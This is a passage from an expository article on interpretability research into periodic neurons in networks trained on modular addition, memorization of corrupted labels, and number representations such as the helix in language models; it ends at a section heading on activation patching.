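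Neuroscientists use similar tests to identify grid cells, neurons in rodents and bats that fire at equally spaced locations in a hexagonal pattern. They compute a grid score, which measures how much better a cell's firing map matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees than when rotated by 30, 90 or 150. In the usual procedure, described by Navratilova, Godfrey and McNaughton (2016) in *Grids from bands, or bands from grids?*, researchers shift the cell's firing times by random amounts, recompute the score, and accept the cell if its real score is above the 95th percentile of scores from the shifted data. In that paper, the cutoff was 0.13 or 0.43, depending on how the score was computed. *A local measure of symmetry and orientation for individual spikes* reports that researchers who used a fixed cutoff had chosen values from 0 to 0.75, and explains why researchers now commonly calculate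 a cutoff for each cell.

We can't copy the time shift directly. Shifting all of a unit's responses by the same amount, wrapping round at the end, changes the phase but not the Fourier power, so every shifted version would score the same as the original.

A full shuffle has a different weakness. *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* argues that the usual shuffling destroys all of a cell's preference for particular places, so comparing the cell with its shuffled data can show that it has such a preference but not that its firing follows a particular pattern. Likewise, a unit that fires only on the numbers 40 to 49 has no repeating pattern, but it will easily beat its shuffled versions because ten neighbouring numbers give an arrow length of 9.84 out of 10 at frequency 1.

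A stricter comparison keeps the clusters intact and moves them to random positions. *Grid Cell Firing Patterns Maintain their Hexagonal Firing Patterns* does this for grid cells, with 1,000 controls per cell that preserve the number and size of the areas where the cell fires. Applied to numbers, this test would correctly find no evidence of periodicity in the unit that fires on 40 to 49, since a single block of ten has the same Fourier power wherever we put it. A unit that fires on 6 to 8, 16 to 18, 26 to 28 and so on would still pass, because randomly placed blocks would rarely be so evenly spaced.

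Navratilova and colleagues also found that a regular pattern can mislead about its source. They simulated two grid cells with the same spacing but offset positions and merged their signals, as can happen when an electrode picks up two neighbouring cells. When a third of the signal came from the second cell, the combination looked like parallel bands and its grid score fell below the cutoff. A merger would be even harder to spot in waves along a number line, because two waves with the same frequency and different phases add up to another wave of that frequency, with nothing in the spectrum to show there were two.

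### Predicting unseen values

The most direct test is to fit a rule to a unit's responses on some numbers and use it to predict the responses on the others. A good fit to the numbers already seen is weak evidence if the rule is flexible enough. A rule that uses all 56 frequencies has 56 sine waves, 56 cosine waves and a constant to adjust, which is enough to reproduce any pattern on 113 values perfectly. Grünwald makes the same point about polynomials, which can pass through any set of points if they have enough terms, but then tend to predict new points badly.

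The earlier prediction that the modulo-113 unit fires above 60 only on 63, 76 and 100 shows how strong this evidence can be. A unit that fired on three of the 52 values above 60 at random would match the prediction once in 22,100 times. There is no need to correct this figure for the search over frequencies, because the search ended before anyone looked at the values above 60.

Accuracy alone can be a poor way to score the predictions. For a unit that fires on numbers ending in 7, predicting that it never fires is right 90% of the time. A periodic rule has to do better, for example by identifying the unseen numbers the unit fires on with few false positives.

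The choice of which numbers to hold back also matters. If a researcher holds back only 44 and the unit fires on every other number from 40 to 49, any smooth curve through those responses will predict the missing one. Holding back a long stretch is a better test of repetition. If a unit fires on 7, 17, 27, 37 and 47 because it repeats every ten numbers, then between 50 and 99 it should fire only on 57, 67, 77, 87 and 97. A smooth curve fitted to the responses up to 49 gives no reliable prediction for that range.

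A failed prediction doesn't prove that a unit is a composite detector. The unit may follow a kind of rule that the researcher didn't try, such as one suited to multiplication, or its rule may hold only over part of the range. A period of 100 is especially hard to test because the test requires numbers above 99, where GPT-J starts to represent numbers differently.

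## Do networks trained on modular addition learn single periodic rules or mixtures?

Most neurons in the modulo-113 transformer follow a single periodic rule. Nanda and colleagues tried to reproduce the output of each of its 512 neurons, over all pairs of inputs, using only one of the five main frequencies. Their formula adds up sines and cosines of that frequency and products of two of them. For 433 neurons (84.6%), it explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output across input pairs.

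To check whether the fitted formulas missed anything that matters to the network, the researchers replaced the output of each of the 433 neurons with its formula and left the other 79 unchanged. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose by only 3%, and accuracy didn't change. The frequencies also stay separate in the neurons' output weights. For example, the weights from the 44 neurons with frequency 14 to the 113 possible answers consist almost entirely of waves of frequency 14.

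The other 79 neurons are harder to classify, because a score below 85% could come from a mixture of frequencies or from a neuron with one frequency that fires on few pairs. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in a plus an equal wave in b, both with the same frequency. After the ReLU, the formula explains about 99% of the variance. But if the neuron has a negative offset, so that it fires on fewer than a tenth of the pairs, the formula explains only about half.

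The network can do modular addition without whatever else these 79 neurons respond to. The output layer uses the neurons' activity almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A single wave in a + b explains 93% to 98% of the variance along each direction. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the activity along these ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed it and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. These results don't rule out that some of the 79 neurons mix frequencies, because a neuron that combined two of the five would contribute along more of the ten directions.

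### How neurons with one frequency produce the answer

Gromov showed that single-frequency neurons are enough to solve the whole task, by writing down weights that do it. In this network, each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. For a frequency f, let A, B and C be the angles 2πfa/p, 2πfb/p and 2πfc/p, where a and b are the inputs and c is a candidate answer. A neuron with phases s and t receives

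cos(A + s) + cos(B + t)

and squares it. Squaring multiplies the two waves together, which produces several terms, including cos(A + B + s + t). This is the useful one, because it depends on the sum of the inputs. The neuron then adds its output to the score of each candidate c, with weight cos(C + s + t). The useful term becomes

½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C + 2s + 2t).

The first half peaks when c is the correct answer. It doesn't depend on the phases s and t, so it is the same for every neuron with this frequency, and its total grows as neurons are added. The rest of each neuron's contribution does depend on the phases, and it cancels across neurons if the phases vary enough.

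Three neurons can be enough for one frequency. Suppose that each treats its two inputs alike (s = t) and that their phases are 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The unwanted parts then contain either 2s, which is 0, 120 and 240 degrees, or 4s, which is 0, 240 and 480 degrees. In both cases the three waves are a third of a cycle apart and add up to zero. The total is

3 cos²((A − B)/2) × cos(A + B − C).

Each neuron in the group responds to many input pairs and raises the scores of many wrong answers, so no single neuron identifies the correct one. The network still needs several frequencies to separate the correct answer from its neighbours on the circle.

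The factor cos²((A − B)/2) is a weakness because it falls to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. It is typical of Zhong and colleagues' "pizza" algorithm, which averages the points for a and b. The average of two opposite points is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. Their "clock" algorithm adds the two angles instead, so the result is always on the circle.

In the pizza algorithm, a neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, so its firing set grows or shrinks as b changes. In an ideal clock, the neuron receives a wave in a + b, so changing b shifts the firing set without changing its size, apart from rounding to whole numbers. With b fixed, the firing set is a single run of labels in both cases. McCracken and colleagues found that a wave in a plus a wave in b fits first-layer neurons well in both kinds of transformer.

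*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves that when neurons treat both inputs alike and cover every frequency evenly, the correct answer gets the highest score, but false peaks half as high appear at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 10, the main peak is at 13 and the false ones are at 6 and 20. Gromov avoids the false peaks by choosing s and t independently, so the terms that produce them cancel too.

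The same paper measures how much this variety matters by building 128-neuron networks. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and below 10⁻¹⁴ with every frequency. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle while keeping every frequency raised the loss to 4.82.

Training finds weights similar to those in Gromov's solution, which requires the output phase to equal the sum of the two input phases. In trained networks, the difference between the output phase and that sum clustered tightly around zero. According to McCracken and colleagues, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues proved in 2023 that a network of this kind, with single-frequency neurons at every frequency, achieves the maximum margin. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, for weights of a given total size.

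The modulo-113 transformer uses only five of its 56 possible frequencies, so it doesn't reach that maximum. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer learn every frequency when each number has its own input, but only a handful if the network also learns an embedding or has more layers. They don't know why, but they show that a handful is enough. With about ln p randomly chosen frequencies (4.7 for p = 113), the correct answer has a 50% chance of leading by at least 15% of the maximum score.

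The output score for an answer c is the sum of five waves of different frequencies. With b fixed, the score is highest for one value of a, so someone who examined only that output unit would see a detector for a single number, even though it is a mixture of five periodic rules.

### Why training settles on one frequency

Random starting weights contain every frequency, so each neuron starts as a mixture. Two recent theories explain how training turns that mixture into a single wave.

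*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) studies two-layer networks that start with very small weights and square the input to each neuron. Early in training, a neuron's weights change direction much faster than they grow, turning towards the direction that best matches the neuron's output to the network's remaining error. For modular addition, the quality of that match is a sum over frequencies. Each frequency contributes the product of three amplitudes, two from the neuron's input weights and one from its output weights, multiplied by a factor for how strongly that frequency appears in the encoding of the numbers.

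A neuron's match with each frequency depends on the product of three wave heights, so concentrating its weights on one frequency gives a better match than spreading them. If the neuron divides its weights equally between two equally strong frequencies, each wave is 1/√2 times as high, and each product is about 0.35 times what it would be with a single frequency. The two products add up to 0.71, so splitting reduces the match by 29%. Kunin and colleagues prove that when one frequency is strongest in the encoding, the only local maxima are neurons that use that frequency alone. Almost every random start therefore leads to a single-frequency neuron.

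Once a group of neurons has learned the strongest frequency, the remaining error no longer contains it, and other neurons start learning the next strongest. In one experiment with modulus 20, the encoding contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The theory gives a lower bound on the wait before the network learns a frequency. This bound is proportional to the inverse cube of the frequency's strength, so halving the strength multiplies the bound by eight, other things being equal.

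In the more usual setup, every number has its own input and all frequencies are equally strong, so the encoding doesn't favour any of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains what decides between them in that case. While the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron grows independently of the others. Let α be the height of its wave in the input weights, β its height in the output weights, and D its misalignment, which is the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase. Then

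dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

while D itself shrinks towards zero. Growth is fastest when D is near zero, and it speeds up as the waves get larger. The frequency that starts with the best combination of height and alignment therefore pulls away from the rest. The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine the winner.

A small initial lead is enough for one frequency to dominate another. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned from the start, with α equal to √2 times β for both, and one starts 10% larger. By the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only tenfold. The larger is then 11 times as large as the smaller and has over 99% of their combined power.

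Both theories rely on squaring, but most of the networks use a ReLU. The results probably carry over. The 512 single-frequency neurons in the second paper used a ReLU to add modulo 23. Replacing it with the square, the fourth power or the absolute value, without retraining, left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with the cube or removing it cut accuracy to about 4%, roughly chance. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. The first part cancels across neurons with different phases, and the second, like a square, is the same for positive and negative inputs of equal size.

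However, ReLU neurons that started with exactly one frequency in the paper's experiment developed small amounts of power at multiples of it, such as three and five times the original. The theory predicts that training pushes towards a multiple r with a strength proportional to 1/r². The experiment and the theorem differ on which layer's weights are limited to odd multiples. Like the multiples that thresholding adds, these don't make a neuron a mixture of separate rules.

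The number of mixtures found also depends on when the network is examined. In a network trained on only 75% of the pairs, neurons were still noisy when the network had just memorized its training data. One frequency was beginning to dominate, but others were still present. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, then removed the weaker frequencies, so examining the network earlier would have revealed many more mixtures.

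*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that theories of this kind start by splitting the weights into Fourier frequencies, and so assume that frequencies are the right way to describe the task. It instead tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training data. Its objection is that the explanation is incomplete, and it does not dispute that single-frequency neurons have been observed. In a generalized version of modular addition, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* also finds that the neurons divide almost equally among the available frequencies.

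*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* proves an exception by constructing a ReLU neuron whose power ends up spread equally over all frequencies. For modulus 113, this would give it the lowest possible IPR, 1/56. The neuron starts out responding to only one pair of inputs, and training then switches it off. In a second version, it stays on and memorizes that pair. For large moduli, random weights would almost never produce the first neuron's starting point. The network also consists of only this neuron, which can't solve the task, and it has no weight decay. The result doesn't conflict with the proof by Morwani and colleagues, which assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for modulus 113. But it means any proof that training produces single frequencies has to assume something about the network's size or how it starts.

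### Neurons with a second frequency

McCracken and colleagues looked for exceptions in ordinary trained networks. They trained three kinds of network to add modulo 59, at four widths from 512 to about 16,000 neurons, with 500 networks of each kind at each width. They fitted each neuron's pre-ReLU input with one wave or the sum of two. Some neurons in the narrower networks had a small second frequency. As width increased, these neurons became rarer and the single wave fitted better.

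The second frequency may appear because all the neurons read the same embedding. When training adjusts the embedding for one group of neurons, a little of that group's frequency can leak into the others. In networks trained modulo 91, the Fourier transform of a typical neuron had a magnitude above 60 at its main frequency, while the magnitudes at other groups' frequencies were usually near 0 and otherwise below 4.

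With a small modulus, we can see how a second frequency changes which values a unit fires for. The table gives the responses of three units modulo 13, all of which peak at 0. The responses to 7 through 12 mirror those to 6 through 1, so 12 has the same response as 1.

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 | −0.97 |
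| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Sum of both | 2 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.33 | 0.14 | −1.33 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit with frequency 1 fires on 11, 12, 0, 1 and 2, which is a run. The unit with frequency 5 fires on 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10, which form a run when multiplied by 5. The unit that adds the two waves fires on 0, 2, 3, 10 and 11, which can also be written as −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3, with gaps at −1 and 1. Multiplying these values by 5 gives the same set, and no other multiplier turns them into a run.

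By the test of a single run, this unit is a composite detector, but it adds two periodic rules rather than firing whenever either one would. It fires where the sum of the two waves is high enough. The value 1 is close to the peak at frequency 1, but the other wave contributes −0.75, so the unit doesn't fire. The value 5 fails for the opposite reason. The two frequencies, their phases and their relative heights are enough to predict the unit's response to every value, whereas a union of unrelated values has no such short description.

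A weak second wave may not break up the set of labels that fire. If the wave with frequency 5 is only a fifth as high as the other, the responses still fall steadily from 0 to 6, and every threshold gives an unbroken run. At half the height, the response to 2 exceeds the response to 1, and some thresholds produce a hole. Holes appear more easily with larger moduli. Modulo 113, neighbouring labels near the peak have almost equal responses, so even a slight second wave can change which of them cross the threshold. The Fourier transform of the unthresholded responses will show one dominant frequency even when the firing set has a few stray holes.

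### Half-frequency neurons and deeper layers

A few neurons follow a wave that completes only half a cycle after relabelling. McCracken and colleagues call these "fine-tuning" neurons and found some in about a quarter of their networks trained modulo 91. The discrete Fourier transform splits any incomplete cycle among several frequencies. In one group of these neurons, the peaks were at 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7, from strongest to weakest, which could be mistaken for a mixture of six rules.

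Half a cycle has at most one peak or one trough, so the firing set, meaning the values at which the wave is above a threshold, forms a single run for any threshold once the labels wrap round. Modulo 113, such a wave has about 72% to 95% of its power at its strongest frequency, depending on its phase. In one network with two groups of four such neurons, deleting a whole group barely affected accuracy.

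Deeper layers are the most important exception. A neuron in the second layer receives input from first-layer neurons of every frequency and can combine those frequencies. In transformers with several layers, McCracken and colleagues found that neurons after the first layer could follow separate waves in a and b, a wave in the sum a + b, or a combination of the two. Fitting the neurons with only one of these forms wasn't enough to keep accuracy at 100%.

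They therefore fitted neurons in layers 2 to 4 with a sum of waves that could include every frequency found in the first layer. They tested these fits in transformers and in simpler networks without attention, training ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. A combination passed only if all ten networks still got every answer right after the fits replaced the neurons. A large share of the combinations passed.

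The fits are strong evidence that deeper neurons are periodic, but they allowed several frequencies per neuron, so they don't show that each neuron has only one. They do limit the possible mixtures, because they used only frequencies from the first layer instead of choosing from all possible frequencies to suit each neuron. A deeper neuron's firing set may have holes under every relabelling, so a test for a single run would class the neuron with detectors of unrelated values. Fitting the neuron with the first layer's frequencies can show that the holes follow a rule.

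## What happens when a network must also memorise arbitrary cases?

In ordinary modular addition, one rule covers every pair of inputs, so a network doesn't need to memorise arbitrary cases. Researchers can create such cases by giving some of the training examples wrong answers. If the training data lists 41 as the answer to 3 + 10 modulo 97, no rule about addition produces that answer, and the network has to memorise it. A network that fits all of this data and also adds unseen pairs correctly must contain both the rule and a store of exceptions. Researchers can then check whether a test distinguishes between the two.

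Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, compare learning a rule while memorising exceptions to learning English verbs. A rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but a speaker has to memorise "went". Their theory shows that a model with enough spare capacity can do both, and that regularisation, which discourages large weights, affects how the model divides its capacity between the rule and the exceptions. The theory covers simple models, so it doesn't show how these two tasks are divided among the neurons of a trained network.

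### Sorting neurons by IPR

Doshi and colleagues looked for that division in networks of 500 neurons, each of which squares its input. They trained the networks to add modulo 97 on half of the 9,409 possible pairs. In their main example, they replaced 35% of the training answers, about 1,650, with random ones. Without regularization, the network reproduced nearly all of its training answers, including the wrong ones, and got nearly all the unseen pairs right.

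The neurons' IPR scores fell into two groups, one high and one low. To find out what each group did, the researchers removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, the network gradually stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorized but stayed accurate on unseen pairs and on correctly labelled training examples. Its training accuracy levelled off at around 65%, the share of examples with correct labels. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, while the memorized errors lasted longer.

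The output scores show the two groups competing. For a corrupted example, the scores have one peak at the correct answer and another at the memorized one, and the network gives whichever answer has the higher peak.

Doshi and colleagues found that the low-IPR neurons both memorise cases and help cancel the unwanted terms from squaring, which the periodic neurons cancel only approximately in a network of limited width. This extra cancellation has little effect on accuracy but a clear effect on the loss. A neuron with a low IPR therefore has weights that are not close to a single wave, but it does not necessarily store exceptions.

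### Weight decay, dropout and BatchNorm

Weight decay removes most of the low-IPR group. At a strength of 5, the network memorised only some of the wrong answers. At 15, it memorised almost none, and it gave the true answers to the corrupted examples even though it was never trained on those answers. At 20, it learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

Pruning also had a different effect at the intermediate strength, where removing the high-IPR neurons first made the network reproduce more of the wrong answers, because fewer periodic neurons were left to outweigh the memorizing ones.

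Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, also replaces low-IPR neurons with high-IPR ones. There are only 48 distinct frequencies modulo 97, so a network of 500 neurons can have about ten neurons for each frequency and still apply the rule when a few are switched off. Memorized answers have less of this redundancy. With too much dropout, the network could neither learn the rule nor memorize its training data.

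BatchNorm rescales each neuron's output and learns a multiplier for it. Doshi and colleagues tested it with 65% of the pairs used for training and 20% of the labels corrupted. The distribution of IPR scores was similar to that without BatchNorm, but the low-IPR neurons had smaller multipliers. Such a network can contain many low-IPR neurons that barely influence its answers, so counting them would overstate how much it has memorised.

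These effects depend partly on the architecture. In transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, weight decay again favoured periodic weights in the input layer. Dropout mostly stopped these networks from learning either the rule or the exceptions, but BatchNorm didn't stop them from memorising.

### Splitting each neuron by frequency

Pruning keeps or removes a neuron as a whole, so it can't separate a rule from exceptions stored in the same neuron. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) split the weights of each neuron instead. They trained ReLU networks with 17 to 4,097 neurons to add modulo 113, again using half of the pairs, and corrupted up to 80% of the labels. At 80%, the training data contains about 5,100 wrong answers and 1,300 correct ones, which cover a tenth of all possible pairs.

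Their method, frequency filtration, works as follows:

1. Take a neuron's three lists of 113 weights, one for the first input, one for the second input and one for the possible answers.
2. Apply the Fourier transform to the answer weights and find the strongest frequency.
3. Keep only that frequency in the answer weights. Keep the same frequency in both lists of input weights, even if another is stronger there.
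4. Put everything that was removed from the three lists into a separate neuron, called the residual.
5. Do this for every neuron, which produces two networks of the original width, and test each one separately.

A filtered neuron consists of three waves with the same frequency. We can describe it with that frequency, three heights and three phases, whereas the original neuron had 339 separate weights.

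Even with 80% of the labels corrupted, the network made of dominant frequencies was almost perfectly accurate on unseen pairs. The residual network kept much of the ability to reproduce the wrong answers but performed poorly on unseen pairs. The original network had learned the rule, but the memorized exceptions kept it from showing in the output.

The filter forces every neuron into the form of the known solution, but this doesn't create the rule, because the filter doesn't choose the phases. If the phase of a neuron's answer weights doesn't equal the sum of its two input phases, the neuron's contribution peaks at the wrong answer, and if the mismatches are random, these contributions cancel across the network. Liu and Lu found that the phases approximately matched after filtering, so training, not the filter, must have set them. The match became less exact as they corrupted more labels.

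The known solution is for neurons that square their inputs, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that matching phases also work with a ReLU. The proof gives each neuron a nonzero frequency f, waves of height 1 and random input phases. On average, a neuron then adds

(4/3π²) × cos(2πf(c − a − b)/p)

to the score of answer c. This is highest, at about 0.135, when c is correct. As the network gets wider, the probability that it gives the correct answer to any particular pair approaches 1.

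After training, Liu and Lu also replaced the network's ReLU activation with a reversed version, which outputs zero for positive inputs and the absolute value of negative ones. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved, while the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers. Reversing a ReLU only flips the sign of the part of its output that is proportional to the input, so the lost answers must have depended on that part, which the rule doesn't need.

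A simpler filter, tried on a transformer, kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong answers the network reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%. The separation was less complete, but this filter left the individual neurons unchanged.

### Selecting whole neurons

Liu and Lu then compared filtering with selecting whole neurons. They ranked the neurons either by IPR or by "strength", the largest contribution a neuron could make to any answer, estimated from its largest weights. They kept the number of top-ranked neurons that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled pairs.

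The two rankings worked about equally well for addition. Both improved accuracy on unseen pairs, especially when few labels were wrong, but much less than filtering did. Filtering the selected neurons improved accuracy further, but it was still well below the accuracy from filtering the whole network. The discarded neurons must therefore have contained useful parts of the rule.

A neuron can contain part of the rule and still have a low IPR. Suppose 20% of the power in its weights is at one frequency and the rest is spread evenly over the other 55. Its IPR is then about 0.05, not far above the 0.035 expected from random weights. But if its phases match, its wave still favours the correct answer, and many such small contributions add up. Filtering removes only the exceptions, while pruning the neuron also removes its contribution to the rule.

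### A rule and its exceptions in one neuron

For example, suppose that memorizing some wrong answers changes the modulo-113 unit with frequency 52, lowering its response to the number 37 by 1 and raising its response to 20 by 0.7. With the same threshold of 0.98, the unit now fires on 0, 13, 20, 50, 63, 76 and 100, with 20 in place of 37. No multiplier modulo 113 turns these into a run of consecutive numbers. But about 97% of the variation in the unit's responses is still at frequency 52, and filtering out everything else gives a wave with almost the same height and phase as the original.

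This unit's responses are the sum of a wave and two exceptions, so it would be partly right to call it a composite detector based on its firing set alone, or periodic based on its Fourier power. It may therefore make more sense to ask which components of a neuron's weights are periodic, and how much each one matters, than to put the whole neuron in one category.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) observed a neuron of this kind in a different task. They trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the training answers wrong. The network first learned to give the right answers even to the corrupted sums, and only later memorized the wrong ones. This let the researchers compare the same neuron before and after it began to handle an exception.

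One of the corrupted examples was 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct answer is 7564). The neuron that mattered most for memorizing it responded strongly to sums of 2,000 to 4,000 and of 7,000 to 9,000. This spacing would be consistent with a period of 5,000, but the possible sums cover less than two such cycles. The neuron kept this broad pattern throughout training, but its response to the corrupted example fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the earlier outputs of all the neurons in one of the higher layers, the network lost much of its ability to reproduce the wrong answers, while its performance on unseen sums hardly changed.

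A neuron in a modular-addition network usually can't make such a precise exception by itself. Its input is one weight for a plus another for b, so lowering the weight for a = 37 lowers its input for all 113 pairs that start with 37. To change the answer for only one of these pairs, training generally has to adjust many neurons so that their changes add up on that pair and mostly cancel on the others. This may be why the exceptions are so hard to remove by pruning.

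The split into a periodic part and a residual is also only approximate. Liu and Lu point out that the weights of the two parts add up to the original weights, but their outputs don't add up to the original outputs. For example, if the periodic part of a neuron's input is 3 and the residual part is −4, the original neuron receives −1 and outputs 0. In the separate networks, the periodic neuron outputs 3 and the residual neuron outputs 0. The original network produces the exception in this case because the residual switches off a neuron that the rule would have switched on, which neither separate network can do alone.

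The residual can also contain things other than exceptions. The filter removes any second frequency and any multiples of the main one, even if they follow a rule. Filtering generally improved accuracy even in networks trained entirely on correct labels, where there were no wrong answers to remove.

Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, found separate evidence that a network's hidden layer can contain a better version of the rule than its output suggests. Pasternak trained a new predictor on the hidden-neuron outputs of a network that had been trained to add modulo 61 with 16% of its labels wrong. The new predictor was almost perfectly accurate on unseen pairs even when up to 32% of its own training labels were wrong, and it outperformed the original type of network. Hidden neurons from a network trained with 32% wrong labels gave worse results. Like the less exact phases Liu and Lu measured,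 this suggests that heavy noise damages the rule as well as hiding it.

### Why the studies disagree

Doshi and colleagues concluded that the network assigns the rule and the exceptions to separate groups of neurons, while Liu and Lu concluded that the two are mixed throughout the network. Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment could detect. In Doshi and colleagues' main example, the network was nearly perfect on unseen pairs before any pruning. Removing the low-IPR neurons showed that the network could apply the rule without them, but they might still have contained redundant parts of it. At 80% noise, the unfiltered network makes many mistakes on unseen pairs, so losing those parts affects its accuracy.

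The amount of noise probably matters most. Liu and Lu found fewer high-IPR neurons as they corrupted more labels, and selecting whole neurons worked best when few labels were wrong. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, which Liu and Lu co-wrote, reports a clearer division at 10% noise. It compares the 100 neurons closest to a single frequency with the 100 furthest from one, in a network of 2,000 neurons. Correctly labelled examples drove most of the first group's weight growth, and corrupted examples had almost no effect on it.

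The activation function may contribute too. Liu and Lu suggest that a ReLU network can store exceptions using the sign of a neuron's input, while the rule works equally well with either sign. Squaring removes the sign, which leaves less freedom to store the rule and exceptions in the same neuron. In networks that square their inputs, accuracy on noisy data stopped improving beyond a certain width, but filtering raised it above that limit. These networks therefore also mix the rule with other components, so the activation function can't be the whole explanation.

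A shortage of neurons is a less likely cause. Doshi and colleagues' network had about 3.3 corrupted examples per neuron, while Liu and Lu's widest network had only about 1.2, even at 80% noise. Extra width does seem to help separation. Liu and Lu looked for the smallest group of low-ranked neurons that could reproduce the wrong answers. In wide enough networks, this group didn't overlap with the neurons they had selected for the rule. Neurons can therefore specialize to some extent without becoming purely periodic or purely memorizing.

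Several other differences make it hard to isolate a cause. Doshi and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps with squared-error loss, while Liu and Lu trained for 200,000 steps with cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the network gives to the labelled answer. Liu and Lu also calculated IPR from the answer weights alone instead of averaging over all three lists, so a neuron with irregular input weights could score higher in their study.

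### IPR and modular multiplication

IPR does not detect the periodic rule behind modular multiplication unless the researcher first relabels each number with its discrete logarithm. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 112, so the relabelling turns multiplication into addition. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 17 is 3⁵ modulo 113, so their product is 3⁹, which is 21.

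*The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that, with the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons in a network trained on multiplication had more than 85% of its power at one frequency. After relabelling, 496 did. A researcher who looked for memorising neurons using the usual order would wrongly suspect all 512.

Liu and Lu ran into this problem when they applied their selection method to multiplication with corrupted labels. Ranking neurons by strength brought a significant improvement, but ranking them by IPR, calculated with the numbers in their usual order, brought no noticeable one. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* calculates IPR after relabelling the numbers, and finds that the average rises as a network learns to multiply modulo 97. IPR therefore works for multiplication only if the researcher already knows how to order the numbers. Strength doesn't require an order, but it measures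 only how much a neuron could affect an answer, so a strong neuron could be periodic, composite or a mixture of the two.

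## Is the number helix in language models one feature or several?

Language models learn numbers from ordinary text, so researchers have no known solution to compare them with, unlike for modular addition. Researchers have described the models' representations of numbers as ten separate features, as a few waves and as a single helix. All three descriptions can fit the same vectors fairly well.

### Ten last digits and four short waves

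In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues studied the components that language models use to get from 7 to 8, or from "Monday" to "Tuesday". They took the vectors that one such component takes as input in Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, and decomposed them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. For each number, they found the direction whose removal most lowered the probability of the next number. On average, 58.5% of the numbers sharing a last digit had the same most important direction. This gave ten "mod 10" features, one per digit.

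The features also worked on other sequences. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the component favour "eighth", the successor of "seventh". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Edits to a lower digit often failed, and for 20 to 29 about two thirds of them gave a result ten too high. The ten features therefore miss some of the information the component uses, including something about size.

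Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, described waves rather than a helix. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to add numbers up to 260, and applied the Fourier transform to each layer's contribution to the scores of the possible answers. The most prominent short waves had periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the model's number embeddings had peaks at the same periods. When the researchers trained the same network on addition from random weights, these peaks did not appear, and accuracy was 94.4% instead of 99.7%.

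The short waves help determine the last digit of the answer, and the long ones give its approximate size. Removing waves with periods of about 10 or less from the attention layers, which move information between words, cut accuracy to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Removing the longer waves from the layers of neurons cut accuracy to 36%, and the errors were multiples of 10.

### Fitting the helix

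Kantamneni and Tegmark put waves and size into one formula, the generalized helix. They model the vector for a number a as

h(a) = C × B(a),

where B(a) lists a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The matrix C gives each of the nine entries a direction and a length in activation space. To find C, the researchers first reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then fitted the nine entries to the reduced vectors by linear regression and converted the result back to the full space.

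"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" uses periods 2, 5 and 10 because the Fourier spectrum of GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 had clear peaks there. The peak at 2 disappeared when one more number was analysed, partly because 361 numbers contain 180½ cycles of period 2, and the half cycle alone lowers a pure wave's peak by about a third. The paper is cautious about long-period peaks but also uses period 100, partly because its peak was large and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

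In the fitted helix, circles with longer periods are larger, and most of the nine directions are roughly at right angles to each other. The main exception is the direction for the sine of period 100, which is similar to the direction for the straight line. The two functions are hard to tell apart over the numbers 0 to 99, because a straight line also has most of its power at period 100.

### Testing the helix with activation patching

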